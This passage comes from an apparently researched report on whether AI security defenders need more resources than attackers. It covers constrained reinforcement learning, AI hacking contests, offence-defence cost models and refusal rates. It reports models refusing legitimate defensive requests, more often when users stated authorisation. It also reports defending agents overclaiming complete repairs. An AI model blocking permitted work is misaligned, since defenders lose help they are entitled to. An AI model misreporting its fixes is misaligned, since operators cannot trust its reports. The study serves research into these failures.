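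Inside the set, the constraint becomes a list of permitted actions for each state. This leaves an ordinary zero-sum game with fewer moves, so by the earlier proof, the constraint cannot raise the reward the agent can guarantee. Outside the set, the agent ignores reward and tries to minimize the violation.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) identifies the states an agent must avoid by working backwards from the end of a task. A state is potentially unsafe if every available action has some chance of leading to an unsafe state or to another potentially unsafe one. A rule can therefore restrict an agent long before the agent is close to breaking it. The paper also explains that rules that apply at every step are stricter than a budget for expected total harm, because a budget allows very dangerous behavior at one step if the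 other steps are safe enough to compensate.

An agent that has learned to obey its rules without an adversary may break them under attack. Li and colleagues compared several learning methods on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, driving a car around a track and walking on two legs. A standard Lagrangian method stayed safe when nobody interfered, but not when an adversary did. Their own method, which trains against both kinds of adversary, stayed safe throughout. It also earned more reward than the standard method even without an adversary, so preparing for attack didn't make the agent worse at its job. However, the test was easier for their method because the adversaries came from its own training.

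The interpretation of the Lagrangian as a price may also fail. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that when an agent must satisfy its constraint under the worst of several possible environments, the best price may no longer reproduce the best permitted result. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the attack that reduces the reward most may differ from the one most likely to cause a violation. Training against a single adversary that pursues a weighted mixture of both aims can leave the agent unprepared for either one alone.

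*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which a shared budget constrains both opponents. Over T games, its learning method keeps both the total shortfall in performance and the total violation of the budget from growing faster than the square root of T, so the average of each shrinks towards zero. But its solution concept assumes that neither side will break the shared budget to gain an advantage, and an unconstrained attacker could use up the whole budget. The paper also cites an earlier proof that no algorithm can keep both totals growing this slowly if an adversary can change the constraints, even when the opponent's play is fixed.

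*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) models contests between robots, such as a touchdown game for four-legged machines, in which a robot loses immediately if it violates a safety constraint. Each robot can win by playing better or by forcing its opponent into a violation. The paper measures exploitability, which is how vulnerable a policy is to an opponent that targets its weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player banned from using rock might divide its play equally between paper and scissors. An opponent that always plays scissors would beat it by an average of half a point per game. The ban makes a loss of a third of a point unavoidable, and the other sixth comes from choosing a poor mix of the two allowed moves.

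### When costly safety checks are rare

Rock is a third of good play in the unrestricted game, whereas many safety rules concern much rarer actions. This suggests a hopeful argument. If developers reserve expensive safety checks for the few actions that could do serious harm, the total cost should stay small. When a share f of an agent's actions costs m times as much as usual, the total is

1 + f(m − 1)

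times what it would have been without the checks. A tenfold cost on 1 percent of actions gives 1.09. Even a hundredfold cost on the same 1 percent gives only 1.99.

This argument works well for agents that write reports or manage a warehouse, but in a contest an opponent can influence f. If an attacker can steer the hospital's defender into situations where 30 percent of its actions need the tenfold check, the total rises from 1.09 to 3.7. A share of 11 percent is enough to double the total. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, rock is the best reply in a third of games against an opponent that plays all three moves equally often. Once a rule bans rock, an adaptive opponent plays scissors two-thirds of the time, so the forbidden move would have been the best reply twice as often.

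The attacker can't push the total above m, so a tenfold check at most multiplies the defender's compute by ten. Provoking checks also takes compute. The attacker gains if it spends two units to make the defender spend nine extra, but not if each provocation takes twenty. Designers can help the defender by reducing the compute that checks need in recurring situations, for example by having a manager decide in advance when the defender may cut off the pharmacy system.

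The formula covers only actions that an agent can still take by using more resources. If the rules forbid an action altogether, the loss can be large even if the action is rare. Wiping the dental practice's server might be one action in ten thousand and still be the one that would have saved the records.

### A test with simulated network defenders

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, June 2026) shows how hard it is to measure the disadvantage that safety constraints create. The experiment used CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated company network in which five agents defend against a scripted attacker for 500 steps. The agents can watch machines, remove intruders, set up decoys, block traffic or restore a machine by wiping and reinstalling it. Restoring takes the machine offline, so Silva set a budget of 50 restores per episode.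 Two other budgets allowed 20 firewall changes and 10 restores made without visible evidence of an intrusion.

The constrained agents were trained on a Lagrangian, which subtracts a weighted penalty for each constraint from the reward. After each batch of episodes, the training program raised the penalty weight for any constraint that had gone over budget and lowered it for any that had stayed under, by 0.01 for each unit of difference. A separate safeguard blocked further actions of a given kind once the agents had used up the budget for it. The closest unconstrained agents had the same network design and differed mainly in having no budgets. The simulator's score, or return, is negative, and numbers closer to zero are better.

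| Defender | Average return | Restores per episode (budget 50) | Episodes over the restore budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
| Acts at random | −5,149 | 426 | 100% |
| Follows simple alert rules | −8,124 | 116 | 100% |
| Best-scoring unconstrained learner | −3,937 | 316 | 100% |
| Unconstrained learner closest to the constrained one | −3,979 | 355 | 100% |
| Constrained learner | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
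| Constrained learner with additional safety components | −8,144 | 48 | 13.8% |

Every unconstrained learner exceeded the restore budget in every episode, averaging 311 to 430 restores. The constrained learner exceeded it in only 2 of 600 episodes, but its return was about 3,000 points worse.

Those 3,000 points can't all be attributed to the constraint, because the constrained learner found a poor policy within its rules, like the rock-paper-scissors player who divides its play equally between paper and scissors. Doing nothing satisfies all three budgets and scored −6,792, so the best permitted policy must score at least that well, but the constrained learner scored slightly worse.

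It also left more than two-thirds of its restore budget unused. Restoring machines probably helps in this simulator, since random agents that did it constantly scored better than idle ones. How the price adjusts may partly explain the unused budget. If agents start out 300 restores over budget, the price rises by 3 in one update. Once they average 15.5 restores, it falls by only about 0.35 per update, so reversing that one increase takes about nine updates. The other two budgets or the automatic block may also have kept the agents from restoring more machines. Silva notes that the theory of exact prices doesn't cover neural networks of this kind.

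The unconstrained learners weren't close to ideal play either. Silva cites published results for the same challenge, where the best hand-written defender scored −113 and the best team of learning agents scored −193. Those scores aren't directly comparable, because they came from a different evaluation procedure that didn't record these budgets, but they suggest that much better defence is possible. A skilled defender that restores machines selectively might lose far less under the same limits. Longer training didn't produce such a defender, as the constrained learner's return was still −6,962 when Silva extended the runs from 200 to 300 episodes.

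The return may not measure what an operator wants. Silva argues that an agent that exceeds its downtime budget every time is unusable, whatever its score. This argument is strong if the budget is realistic. A company whose security system wiped machines hundreds of times in one incident would probably switch it off. But Silva chose the limit of 50 as a stress test for the simulator and did not report how the results would change with a looser one. Silva also counted restores rather than the hours of work they interrupted.

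Silva defines an acceptable episode as one in which the defenders contain the intrusion and stay within every budget. An operator would want to know how often that happens, but the main results list return and restore violations separately. They also include the rate of catastrophic episodes, in which the average alert level passes a set threshold, which was zero for the constrained learner and 3.5 percent for its unconstrained counterpart. The defender that did nothing also had no catastrophic episodes, so this measure can't show that the constrained agents were protecting the network.

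Silva also trained an attacker to exploit each finished defender. At worst, the unconstrained defender's return fell by 1,147 points and the constrained defender's by 476. Constraints may make a defender harder to exploit, or the constrained defender may just do too little to give an attacker much to exploit. The test covered one training run per method.

These budgets are operational constraints, not safety constraints. The same mathematics applies to a limit on harm to bystanders, but the loss might be much larger or smaller. Defenders built on language models may also respond differently. The next section covers trials with them.

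### When a restriction helps a learner

In another study from June 2026, *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026), a restriction appeared to help the side that had to obey it. The study modelled a network of five machines: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup. The defender has to keep at least three machines active and must never let the attacker compromise or destroy the database and the backup at the same time. The attacker can spread to a connected machine, destroy one it has compromised or do nothing. In the main version, a rule limits it to two destroy actions per attack.

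They first solved the game exactly. The defender can guarantee safety from 23,730 of the 150,000 possible states when the limit applies to the attacker, and from 20,526 when it doesn't. This agrees with the theorem about removing options. They prove for their own setting that restricting the attacker never shrinks the set of states from which the defender can stay safe, and they add that restricting the defender could shrink it.

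Both sides then learned by playing 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, with the defender confined to moves that preserved its guarantee. The attacker tried to reduce the share of clean machines. A machine counted as clean if the attacker had not compromised or destroyed it and the defender had not disconnected it. By the end of training, the defender kept 53.9 percent of machines clean against the restricted attacker and 47.5 percent against the unrestricted one. The restriction therefore left the attacker weaker at the end, although the restricted attacker had been doing better until about episode 1,769.

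Hsain and Almuhammadi trace this to how the attacker explores. At the start of training, it chooses half its moves at random from fifteen possible actions, three types for each of the five machines. Only the five spread actions can reduce the number of clean machines. Destroying a machine cannot, because the attacker has to compromise it first. Once the restricted attacker has used its two destroy actions, only ten actions remain, so half of its random moves are attempts to spread, compared with a third for the unrestricted attacker. The limit therefore kept the restricted attacker from wasting random moves on further destruction early in training. As training went on, the unrestricted attacker learned to spread more often and found good uses for unlimited destruction.

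None of this contradicts the theorem, which compares the best strategies available with and without a rule. Removing an option can't help an agent that plays optimally, because it can leave bad options unused, but it may help a learner that doesn't yet know which options are bad. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent that always plays paper beats it by an average of a quarter of a point per game. A rule limiting rock to a third of moves would remove that loss if the player split the rest equally between paper and scissors. Another difference is that the theorem concerns whether the defender can keep its critical machines safe, while the training results show how many machines stay clean.

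The result of a test for lasting disadvantage can depend on when the test ends. An experimenter who stopped at episode 1,000 would have concluded that the limit helped the attacker, but the full run showed the opposite. In this network, the limit also mattered less than the layout. Lifting the limit lowered the share of clean machines by 6.4 percentage points, whereas removing a forgotten connection from the gateway to the workstation, with the limit still in place, raised that share by 26.8 points.

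## Whether defence costs more than attack in computer security

A common saying in computer security is that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to cover them all. The forgotten connection in Hsain and Almuhammadi's network is an example of this many-to-one problem. If the saying is right, safety rules don't account for all of a defender's disadvantage.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) summarises three other arguments for an attacker's advantage, none of which involves a safety rule. Repairs are expensive and slow to reach the machines that need them, especially in places such as hospitals. Attackers can fail often and try again. Defenders also have to keep their systems reliable and available while protecting them.

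### One weakness against many

If each of n machines has an independent chance q of an open hole, the chance that at least one has a hole is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For the hospital group's thirty computers and a q of 2 percent, this gave 45 percent. For three hundred computers it gives 99.8 percent. To reduce the risk to 5 percent, a defender would have to cut q to about 0.17 percent with thirty computers and about 0.017 percent with three hundred. A defender with a larger network therefore has to protect more machines, and protect each one better, to keep the risk the same.

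But the formula gives the chance that a hole exists, and the attacker still has to find it. An attacker with time to examine only five of the thirty computers would find a hole about 10 percent of the time. Faster automated search moves the chance of finding a hole from 10 percent towards 45, so the saying becomes more accurate as AI speeds up searching.

The formula also assumes that the machines fail independently. If all thirty computers are copies of one installation, either all of them have the hole or none does, and the chance of a hole is back to 2 percent. But an attacker who finds the hole can enter every machine.

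### What defenders get in return

Defenders own the system, so they can read its code, log in as administrator, change its layout and plant decoys, while an attacker starts outside and has to guess. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) describes computer scientist Adam Chlipala's argument that most software was safe only because experts' time was scarce and nobody thought it worth attacking. Automated tools for finding flaws remove that protection, but they also let developers scan their own code before anyone else has access to it. Chlipala also recommends formal verification, because a mathematical proof can rule out a whole category of bug.

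A second advantage is that when a developer fixes a flaw in a widely used program, the same patch works for every user, and an attacker who relied on that flaw has to find another. This advantage is limited because someone still has to install the patch. In *VulnGym* (2026), a simulator for testing repair policies, the time needed to patch a flaw can depend on its type and on how many machines it affects. News of a repair can also help attackers. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a blogger whose AI agents found an exploit (a way to use a flaw to break in) from a rough idea of what the flaw was about, before the public patch was available.

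Defenders can also stop an attack after it has begun. Suppose the hospital's attacker needs five more steps after getting in, and the defender has an independent 20 percent chance of detecting and stopping the attack at each step. The attacker then completes all five with probability 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. Multiplying this by the 45 percent chance of an open hole reduces the risk of theft to about 15 percent.

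This reply is weaker when attackers can easily retry. Ten independent attempts through a hole that stays open would succeed at least once about 98 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a defender who catches an intruder often learns which hole to close. The strength of the reply therefore depends on whether the defender can act on what it learns before the next attempt.

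### How much security is worth buying

The saying also assumes that a defender has to cover everything, but few defenders should try to. The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model of this choice in 2002. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the defender spends nothing more, and let L be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anybody attempts one. Spending z reduces the chance of success from v to S(z, v). The defender picks the z that minimises

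S(z, v) × L + z,

which means it stops when another dollar of spending would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best z is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vL. Other researchers have since constructed cases in which the limit fails.

Suppose a theft of records would cost the hospital group $2 million, there is a 50 percent chance of an attempt this year, and half of all attempts would succeed. The expected loss is $500,000, so the limit on spending is about $184,000. If the chance of success follows S = v/(1 + z/50,000), so that the first $50,000 of spending halves it, the best budget is about $108,000. That leaves an expected loss of about $158,000, and reducing it further would cost more than it would save. If cheap AI agents then make an attempt certain, the best budget rises to about $174,000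 and the remaining expected loss to about $224,000.

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the attacker doesn't respond to what the defender does, so the model can't show which side needs more resources. Researchers usually study that question using the offence-defence balance, the ratio of the cost of an attack to the cost of defending against it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict*, a 2025 review, reports that scholars seem to lean towards an advantage for offence but have not reached a consensus.

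Slayton (2017) argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that the balance can be assessed only for particular organisations with particular skills and technologies, and that the assessment should include what each side stands to gain as well as what it spends. Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged machinery in Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. According to a Belfer Center policy brief based on the article, Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost the defenders, and achieved relatively little. The brief attributes much of the apparent advantage of offence to attackers' simpler goals and to poor management by defenders. Neither cause comes from the role alone, and a hospital, for example, could remove some of its disadvantage through better management, without new technology.

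An essay on the blog The Course Correct makes a similar point with invented countries. Seizing half of a mountainous country might cost an invader three times what it costs to defend, while seizing all of it might cost the same as defending it, because the small population has to spread out. Likewise, the hospital's defender could have the advantage against an attacker who wants to steal every patient's record, but not against one who wants a single record.

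### When both sides invest more

Even for a specific pair of opponents, the balance can change as their investments grow. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) measure the balance as the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect a given degree of success. If that degree of success is an even chance of winning, their ratio equals the resource multiple for the defender's role. They point out that older definitions treated the ratio as a constant, so that an attacker who needed $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence would need $6 million to overcome a $2 million one. But the ratio need not stay constant. For example, a wall along half of a border is easy to walk around, so doubling its length can make it far more than twice as useful.

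Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude from simple models that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later, both in ground invasions and in cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. A small increase mostly helps the attacker find gaps that the defender hasn't covered, but with enough investment the defender covers nearly everything.

A calculation much simpler than theirs shows the pattern. Suppose a program contains thirty flaws, and each side independently finds a share f of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use a given flaw with probability f(1 − f). The probability that the attacker can use at least one is 1 − [1 − f(1 − f)]^30.

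| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 10% | 94% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 94% |
| 99% | 26% |
| 99.9% | 3% |

Although the two sides have equal ability in every row, the attacker is almost certain to get in over most of the range and almost certain to fail at the end of it. If software security works roughly this way, the defender's disadvantage is large during the middle of the AI transition and then fades.

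The hopeful result in the last row assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If both sides find 99.9 percent of the flaws but the defender repairs only 90 percent of those it finds, the attacker's chance rises back to 96 percent. The calculation also leaves out new flaws, which developers add whenever they change the program.

### Finding flaws is getting cheaper faster than fixing them

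Sistany argues that repair is now the main limit on defence, citing Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. According to the report, organisations fully repaired 26 percent of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days, and the share of flaws that nobody had started to repair rose from 12 to 16 percent.

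The security company Qualys, which helped with that report, found that the median repair still took nine days from detection to closure. Over the same period, the number of such cases grew by 78 percent, from about 296 million to 527 million, and security teams reached a smaller share of the flaws.

AI can already write many patches. Sistany cites research systems that produce plausible ones for more than 80 percent of the flaws on some benchmarks. But writing the patch may be a small part of the job. Someone also has to work out what else the change could break, adapt it to older versions, schedule a release and persuade customers to upgrade. Sistany admits to not having measured this, and knows of no published breakdown of repair costs that would settle it. The Verizon figures also concern organisations installing existing patches, not writing them.

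Sistany adds that teams first fix the flaws that take the least work. The flaws left unrepaired are therefore often mistakes in a system's basic design, which tend to be valuable to attackers. There are exceptions, such as memory errors in code that reads files from strangers, which take little work to fix and are very useful to an attacker.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, an October 2026 paper, offers a way to compare spending on discovery with spending on repair. An attacker finds a flaw at rate ra, where a is its search effort and r is how productive that effort is, and the defender finds the same flaw at rate m. If the attacker is first, it can use the flaw until the defender repairs it, which takes 1/μ on average. With these rates, the attacker comes first with probability ra/(ra + m), which is Tullock's formula with an exponent of 1. The expected time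 under attack is

[ra / (ra + m)] × (1/μ).

If both sides search for flaws equally fast and a repair takes 40 days, the expected time under attack is 20 days. Doubling the speed of the defender's search reduces it to about 13 days, while halving the repair time reduces it to 10. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that a flaw can attract more attackers the longer it stays open, because active attackers draw in others. The paper's model treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks, so a defender that patches much faster can still fall behind if it doesn't find flaws quickly enough.

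### Twenty-three matches between identical agents

Balassone and colleagues tested AI attackers against AI defenders in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking competitions. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other team's. Each team ran one attacking agent and one defending agent, for a total of 46 team deployments. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025. The defending agent started with full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent received only its target's address.

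A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing two hidden files, or flags, from its opponent and up to 200 for keeping its own services running. The study compared how often attackers gained initial access (any working foothold on the opponent's machine) with how often defenders succeeded under increasingly strict definitions of success.

| Outcome | Deployments (of 46) | Share | p-value against initial access |
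|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains initial access | 13 | 28.3% | – |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.0193 |
| Defender patches and keeps full availability | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Defender patches, keeps full availability and has no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

Defence succeeded almost twice as often as attack under the loosest definition of success. But 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw did not keep their services fully available. Agents often broke a service by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. The defender's lead disappeared when success also required full availability.

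Balassone and colleagues describe the results under the stricter definitions as near-parity, but the sample is too small to establish that. Under the strictest definition, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 4-point lead for defence to a 30-point lead for attack. In addition, the two teams in each match faced the same machine, so the 46 deployments provide less information than 46 independent trials would.

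The two outcomes also differ in difficulty. A defender got credit for patching one flaw even if others stayed open, and the attacker's access rate depended partly on how well the opposing agent defended. Under the strictest definition of a successful defence, the defender got credit when an attacker failed through its own mistakes.

Twelve of the matches were draws, most often because neither team captured a flag or lost a service. Captured flags decided only three of the other eleven. Attackers captured the easier flag in 6 of the 46 deployments and the harder one in 1, perhaps because 15 minutes was too short for a full attack. People sometimes had to steer the agents, which struggled with a standard tool for controlling a hacked machine.

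Speed mattered in at least one match, on a machine named Opera. One team's defender fixed three flaws early enough that the other team's attacks on them failed. The other team's defender found one of the same flaws only after an intruder had used it. Both teams had the same model and the same flaws, so fixing a flaw a few minutes earlier was enough to change the result.

The attackers were also told not to use denial-of-service attacks (overloading a service to make it unavailable), destroy system files or guess passwords by brute force. The defenders were told to keep services running and not to change passwords or block all incoming connections. The study therefore compares the two roles and shows how much operational constraints matter, but it doesn't test a defender against an unconstrained attacker. An attacker free to overload its opponent's services could have made full availability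 much harder to maintain.

The study by Balassone and colleagues doesn't show how many times an attacker's resources a defender needs either. The agents cost $194 in total, or around $4 per team per match, but these figures combine each team's attacker and defender. The researchers also did not test defenders with larger budgets.

The follow-up matches in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* lasted 20 minutes and used ten purpose-built machines. Models tied in 40 to 50 percent of the matches. Attackers seldom captured flags, and services often ran badly or went down. In a separate comparison on two machines, the software around a model also mattered a great deal. The system built by the benchmark's creators scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best, but they had also designed the contest.

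### What attack and defence cost per success

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) recorded what AI agents spent on attack and defence tasks. The attack test was Cybench, a set of 39 hacking puzzles. The defence test, BOTS v1, had 31 scored questions about two past intrusions at a fictional company, which agents answered by searching the company's security logs. Each agent attempted every task three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt.

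The figures below are the total cost of each model's attempts divided by the number that succeeded. They exclude models that refused most of the hacking puzzles.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Cost per solved puzzle | Log questions answered correctly | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $1.06 | 96.8% | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $0.39 | 90.3% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | $0.48 | 82.8% | $0.56 |
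| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | $0.44 | 93.5% | $0.34 |

For two of these models a defensive success cost less than an offensive one, and for the other two it cost more, as one would expect from Slayton's argument. The ratio of the two costs doesn't show how many times an attacker's resources a defender would need, though, because the puzzles and the log questions are different tasks and no agent was trying to stop another.

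The study is more useful for showing how much extra spending improves results. Raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased DeepSeek v4 Flash's success rate on the puzzles from 76 to 86 percent. On the log questions, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent of the available points.

Tool calls, the agent's individual searches and commands, followed a similar pattern. DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new puzzles after 800 calls. On the log questions, the strongest models had nearly reached their best results within about 20 calls, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with 603 calls in total, compared with 4,450 for DeepSeek v4 Flash. Kassianik and colleagues think extra attempts help an attacker recover from false starts, but an investigator who has missed the important piece of evidence mostly spends the money on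 more searches.

This suggests that strength responds less to resources (a lower α in Tullock's formula) for investigation than for attack, which would disadvantage defenders if it held in real contests. But GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, gaining about 7 points on the log questions and under 3 on the puzzles when it could spend more than $0.80.

The log questions are also old and public, and some models could answer many of them from memory, which limits how much extra searching can help. With no tools and no context, GPT-5.5 got 55 percent of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 got 50 percent.

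### Attack and repair on the same flaws

A fairer comparison has attackers and defenders work on the same flaw. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) did this with three AI systems and 209 publicly known memory flaws. An attack succeeded if it triggered the flaw, and a repair succeeded if it stopped the program from showing signs of the exploit.

| Model | Successful attacks (of 209) | Successful repairs (of 209) |
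|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 ran in the same software, so comparing them gives some indication of how progress affects attack and repair. The newer GPT-5.5 had 40 more successful attacks but only 3 more successful repairs. Two models are too few to establish a trend. GPT-5.5 also has little room left to improve at attacking these flaws, while it still fails to repair 31 of them.

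Heldt and colleagues also used five software environments whose flaws had no public solutions. The average score across seven AI systems was higher for repair than for attack in two environments and lower in three. Repair also scored higher in two further sets of cryptography tasks. Whether repair or attack did better varied with the model and the type of flaw, as it did in the comparison of costs.

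Some repairs that passed the first test were still unsound. In 92 of 524 checks made after the defender had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still worked. In a separate series of rounds, an attacker that could read the defender's patch and try again won 115 of 117. Attackers got around working repairs less often than that, because a patch that failed to build or broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail. In at least one of them, the attacker read a patch that had passed its test and then defeated it.

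The defending agents also often overrated their own repairs. In the five environments with no public solutions, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 cases with known scores, and 9 of those repairs earned less than full marks. A repair is harder to test than an exploit, because a defender has to show that no exploit works and that the program still does its job, while an attacker usually learns at once whether an exploit works.

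There is still no good estimate of what this difficulty costs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, but not how much they spend doing so. Heldt and colleagues compare success rates, not spending. Estimating the ratio of a defender's resources to an attacker's would require the cost of finding, exploiting and fully repairing the same set of flaws, including installing the repair on every affected machine.

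### What would remain without safety rules

If the hospital lifted every safety constraint on its defender, the defender could wipe the dental practice's server and deceive whoever launched the attack. It would still have to protect thirty computers, test its patches, install them on every machine and keep the wards running in the meantime. Those burdens are role asymmetry. So is the 30-point drop in Balassone and colleagues' study between patching a flaw and patching it while maintaining full availability, since no safety rule caused it.

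Some rules are harder to classify. The defender waits nine minutes for a manager's approval before it cuts off the pharmacy system. If the purpose is to protect patients, the wait looks like a safety constraint, but a hospital that cared only about its own operations might keep the same rule to avoid an expensive outage. One test is whether an owner indifferent to harming other people would drop the rule. Such an owner would immediately drop the ban on damaging bystanders' machines. It would probably still require some form of approval for shutting down its own pharmacy system, so only the delay beyond what that approval would take is due to safety constraints.

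Tullock's formula shows how the burdens of defending and of following safety rules combine. Suppose that α is 1, that defending leaves an agent with a third of the strength it would have as an attacker, and that its safety rules halve what remains. The defender then needs six times the attacker's resources for an even chance. Lifting the rules would only reduce the multiple to three. If defending instead doubled the agent's strength, because it knows its own network, it would need only the same resources as the attacker under the same rules. This assumes that the rules reduce strength by the same fraction in either role. They may weaken a defender more, because an adaptive attacker can create situations in which the rules restrict it.

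## What refusals and access limits cost defenders and attackers

Refusals and filters restrict everyone who uses the model, whereas a rule against damaging bystanders' machines weakens only the side that obeys it. An attacker can break in with a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program showing that a flaw can be used, and a defender can use the same program to check that a patch works. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviews and patches code but won't write proof-of-concept exploits. The reason for caution, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, is that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them with no human directing it along the way.

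The hospital's defender may therefore gain from a safeguard that sometimes blocks its own requests, if the attacker loses more.

### How often models refuse defenders

The most detailed figures come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations with three models from 2024, each started by a student's request. It found a total of 291 outright refusals, deflections and answers too vague to act on.

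| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With offensive terms, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without offensive terms | 11.2% |
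| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |

The models refused requests with offensive terms 2.72 times as often as the rest. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but the rates average out to 12.2 percent only if about one request in twenty contained such a term and the other group was everything else. Students who wrote "payload" may also have been asking for riskier things. The words alone don't seem to explain the refusals. A statistical model based only on whether requests contained offensive terms and statements of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance, while one based on a numerical summary of each request's meaning did much better. The models probably refused requests that resembled harmful ones in their training, as many defensive requests do.

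More surprisingly, students who said they were on the defending team, or that the competition was official, got more refusals. When the researchers removed those statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. Some of the drop may come from asking a second time, because the paper describes rewriting requests that the models had refused. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to distrust claims of authorisation because attackers often make false ones. Some distrust is reasonable, since a text message can't prove who sent it.

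The counts are rough. A program identified refusals by searching for common refusal phrases, and three of the researchers checked 200 of its decisions. The program had found refusals in 50 percent of that sample, while the researchers found them in 35 percent. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but their agreement figures imply that the program also missed about 5 refusals among the 100 answers it had not flagged. If the same error rates held for all 2,390 conversations, the false alarms and misses would roughly cancel, leaving the total near 12 percent. The rates for individual tasks could still be too high or too low.

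The study also treats every request as legitimate because it came from the competition. One example is a request for a program that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, which would be as useful to an attacker as to a student.

All three models are now old, but the problem persists. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledged the same month, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. A month earlier, commercial models' safeguards had hindered Hugging Face's investigators in the same way.

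### From refusals to resources

How many more resources a defender needs depends on how often the models refuse and how much extra work each refusal causes. If a refused task takes three times as much work as an answered one, the earlier formula for safety checks implies that a defender facing the 12.2 percent refusal rate needs 1.24 times the resources. For system hardening, where the models refused 43.8 percent of requests, the defender needs 1.88 times.

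Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals are worse for autonomous agents because they can't rephrase a request or fall back on manual work as a student can. Suppose an agent has to analyse malware and then harden the machine it came from. At the refusal rates in the study, and if refusals were independent, it would get help with both steps only 37 percent of the time. But the operator can build the agent to alert a person or to pass a refused task to a second model, much as Hugging Face's staff did by hand. With a second model, the extra work is keeping it ready.

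The competition could have shown whether refusals affect who wins. The study's methods include comparing each team's refusal rate with its score, but the results don't include the comparison. Even a reported link would have been hard to interpret, because the teams that asked for the most help with malware might also have been the most skilled.

OpenAI's tests show that a model that completes few security requests can be about as skilled as one that completes most of them, or even more skilled. On requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits together and bypassing logins, the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, completed 95.0 percent, and its predecessor GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 percent. But when OpenAI removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, the model did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at developing full exploits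 for the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, within the standard limit of 300 turns. It also did better at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports.

### What attackers lose

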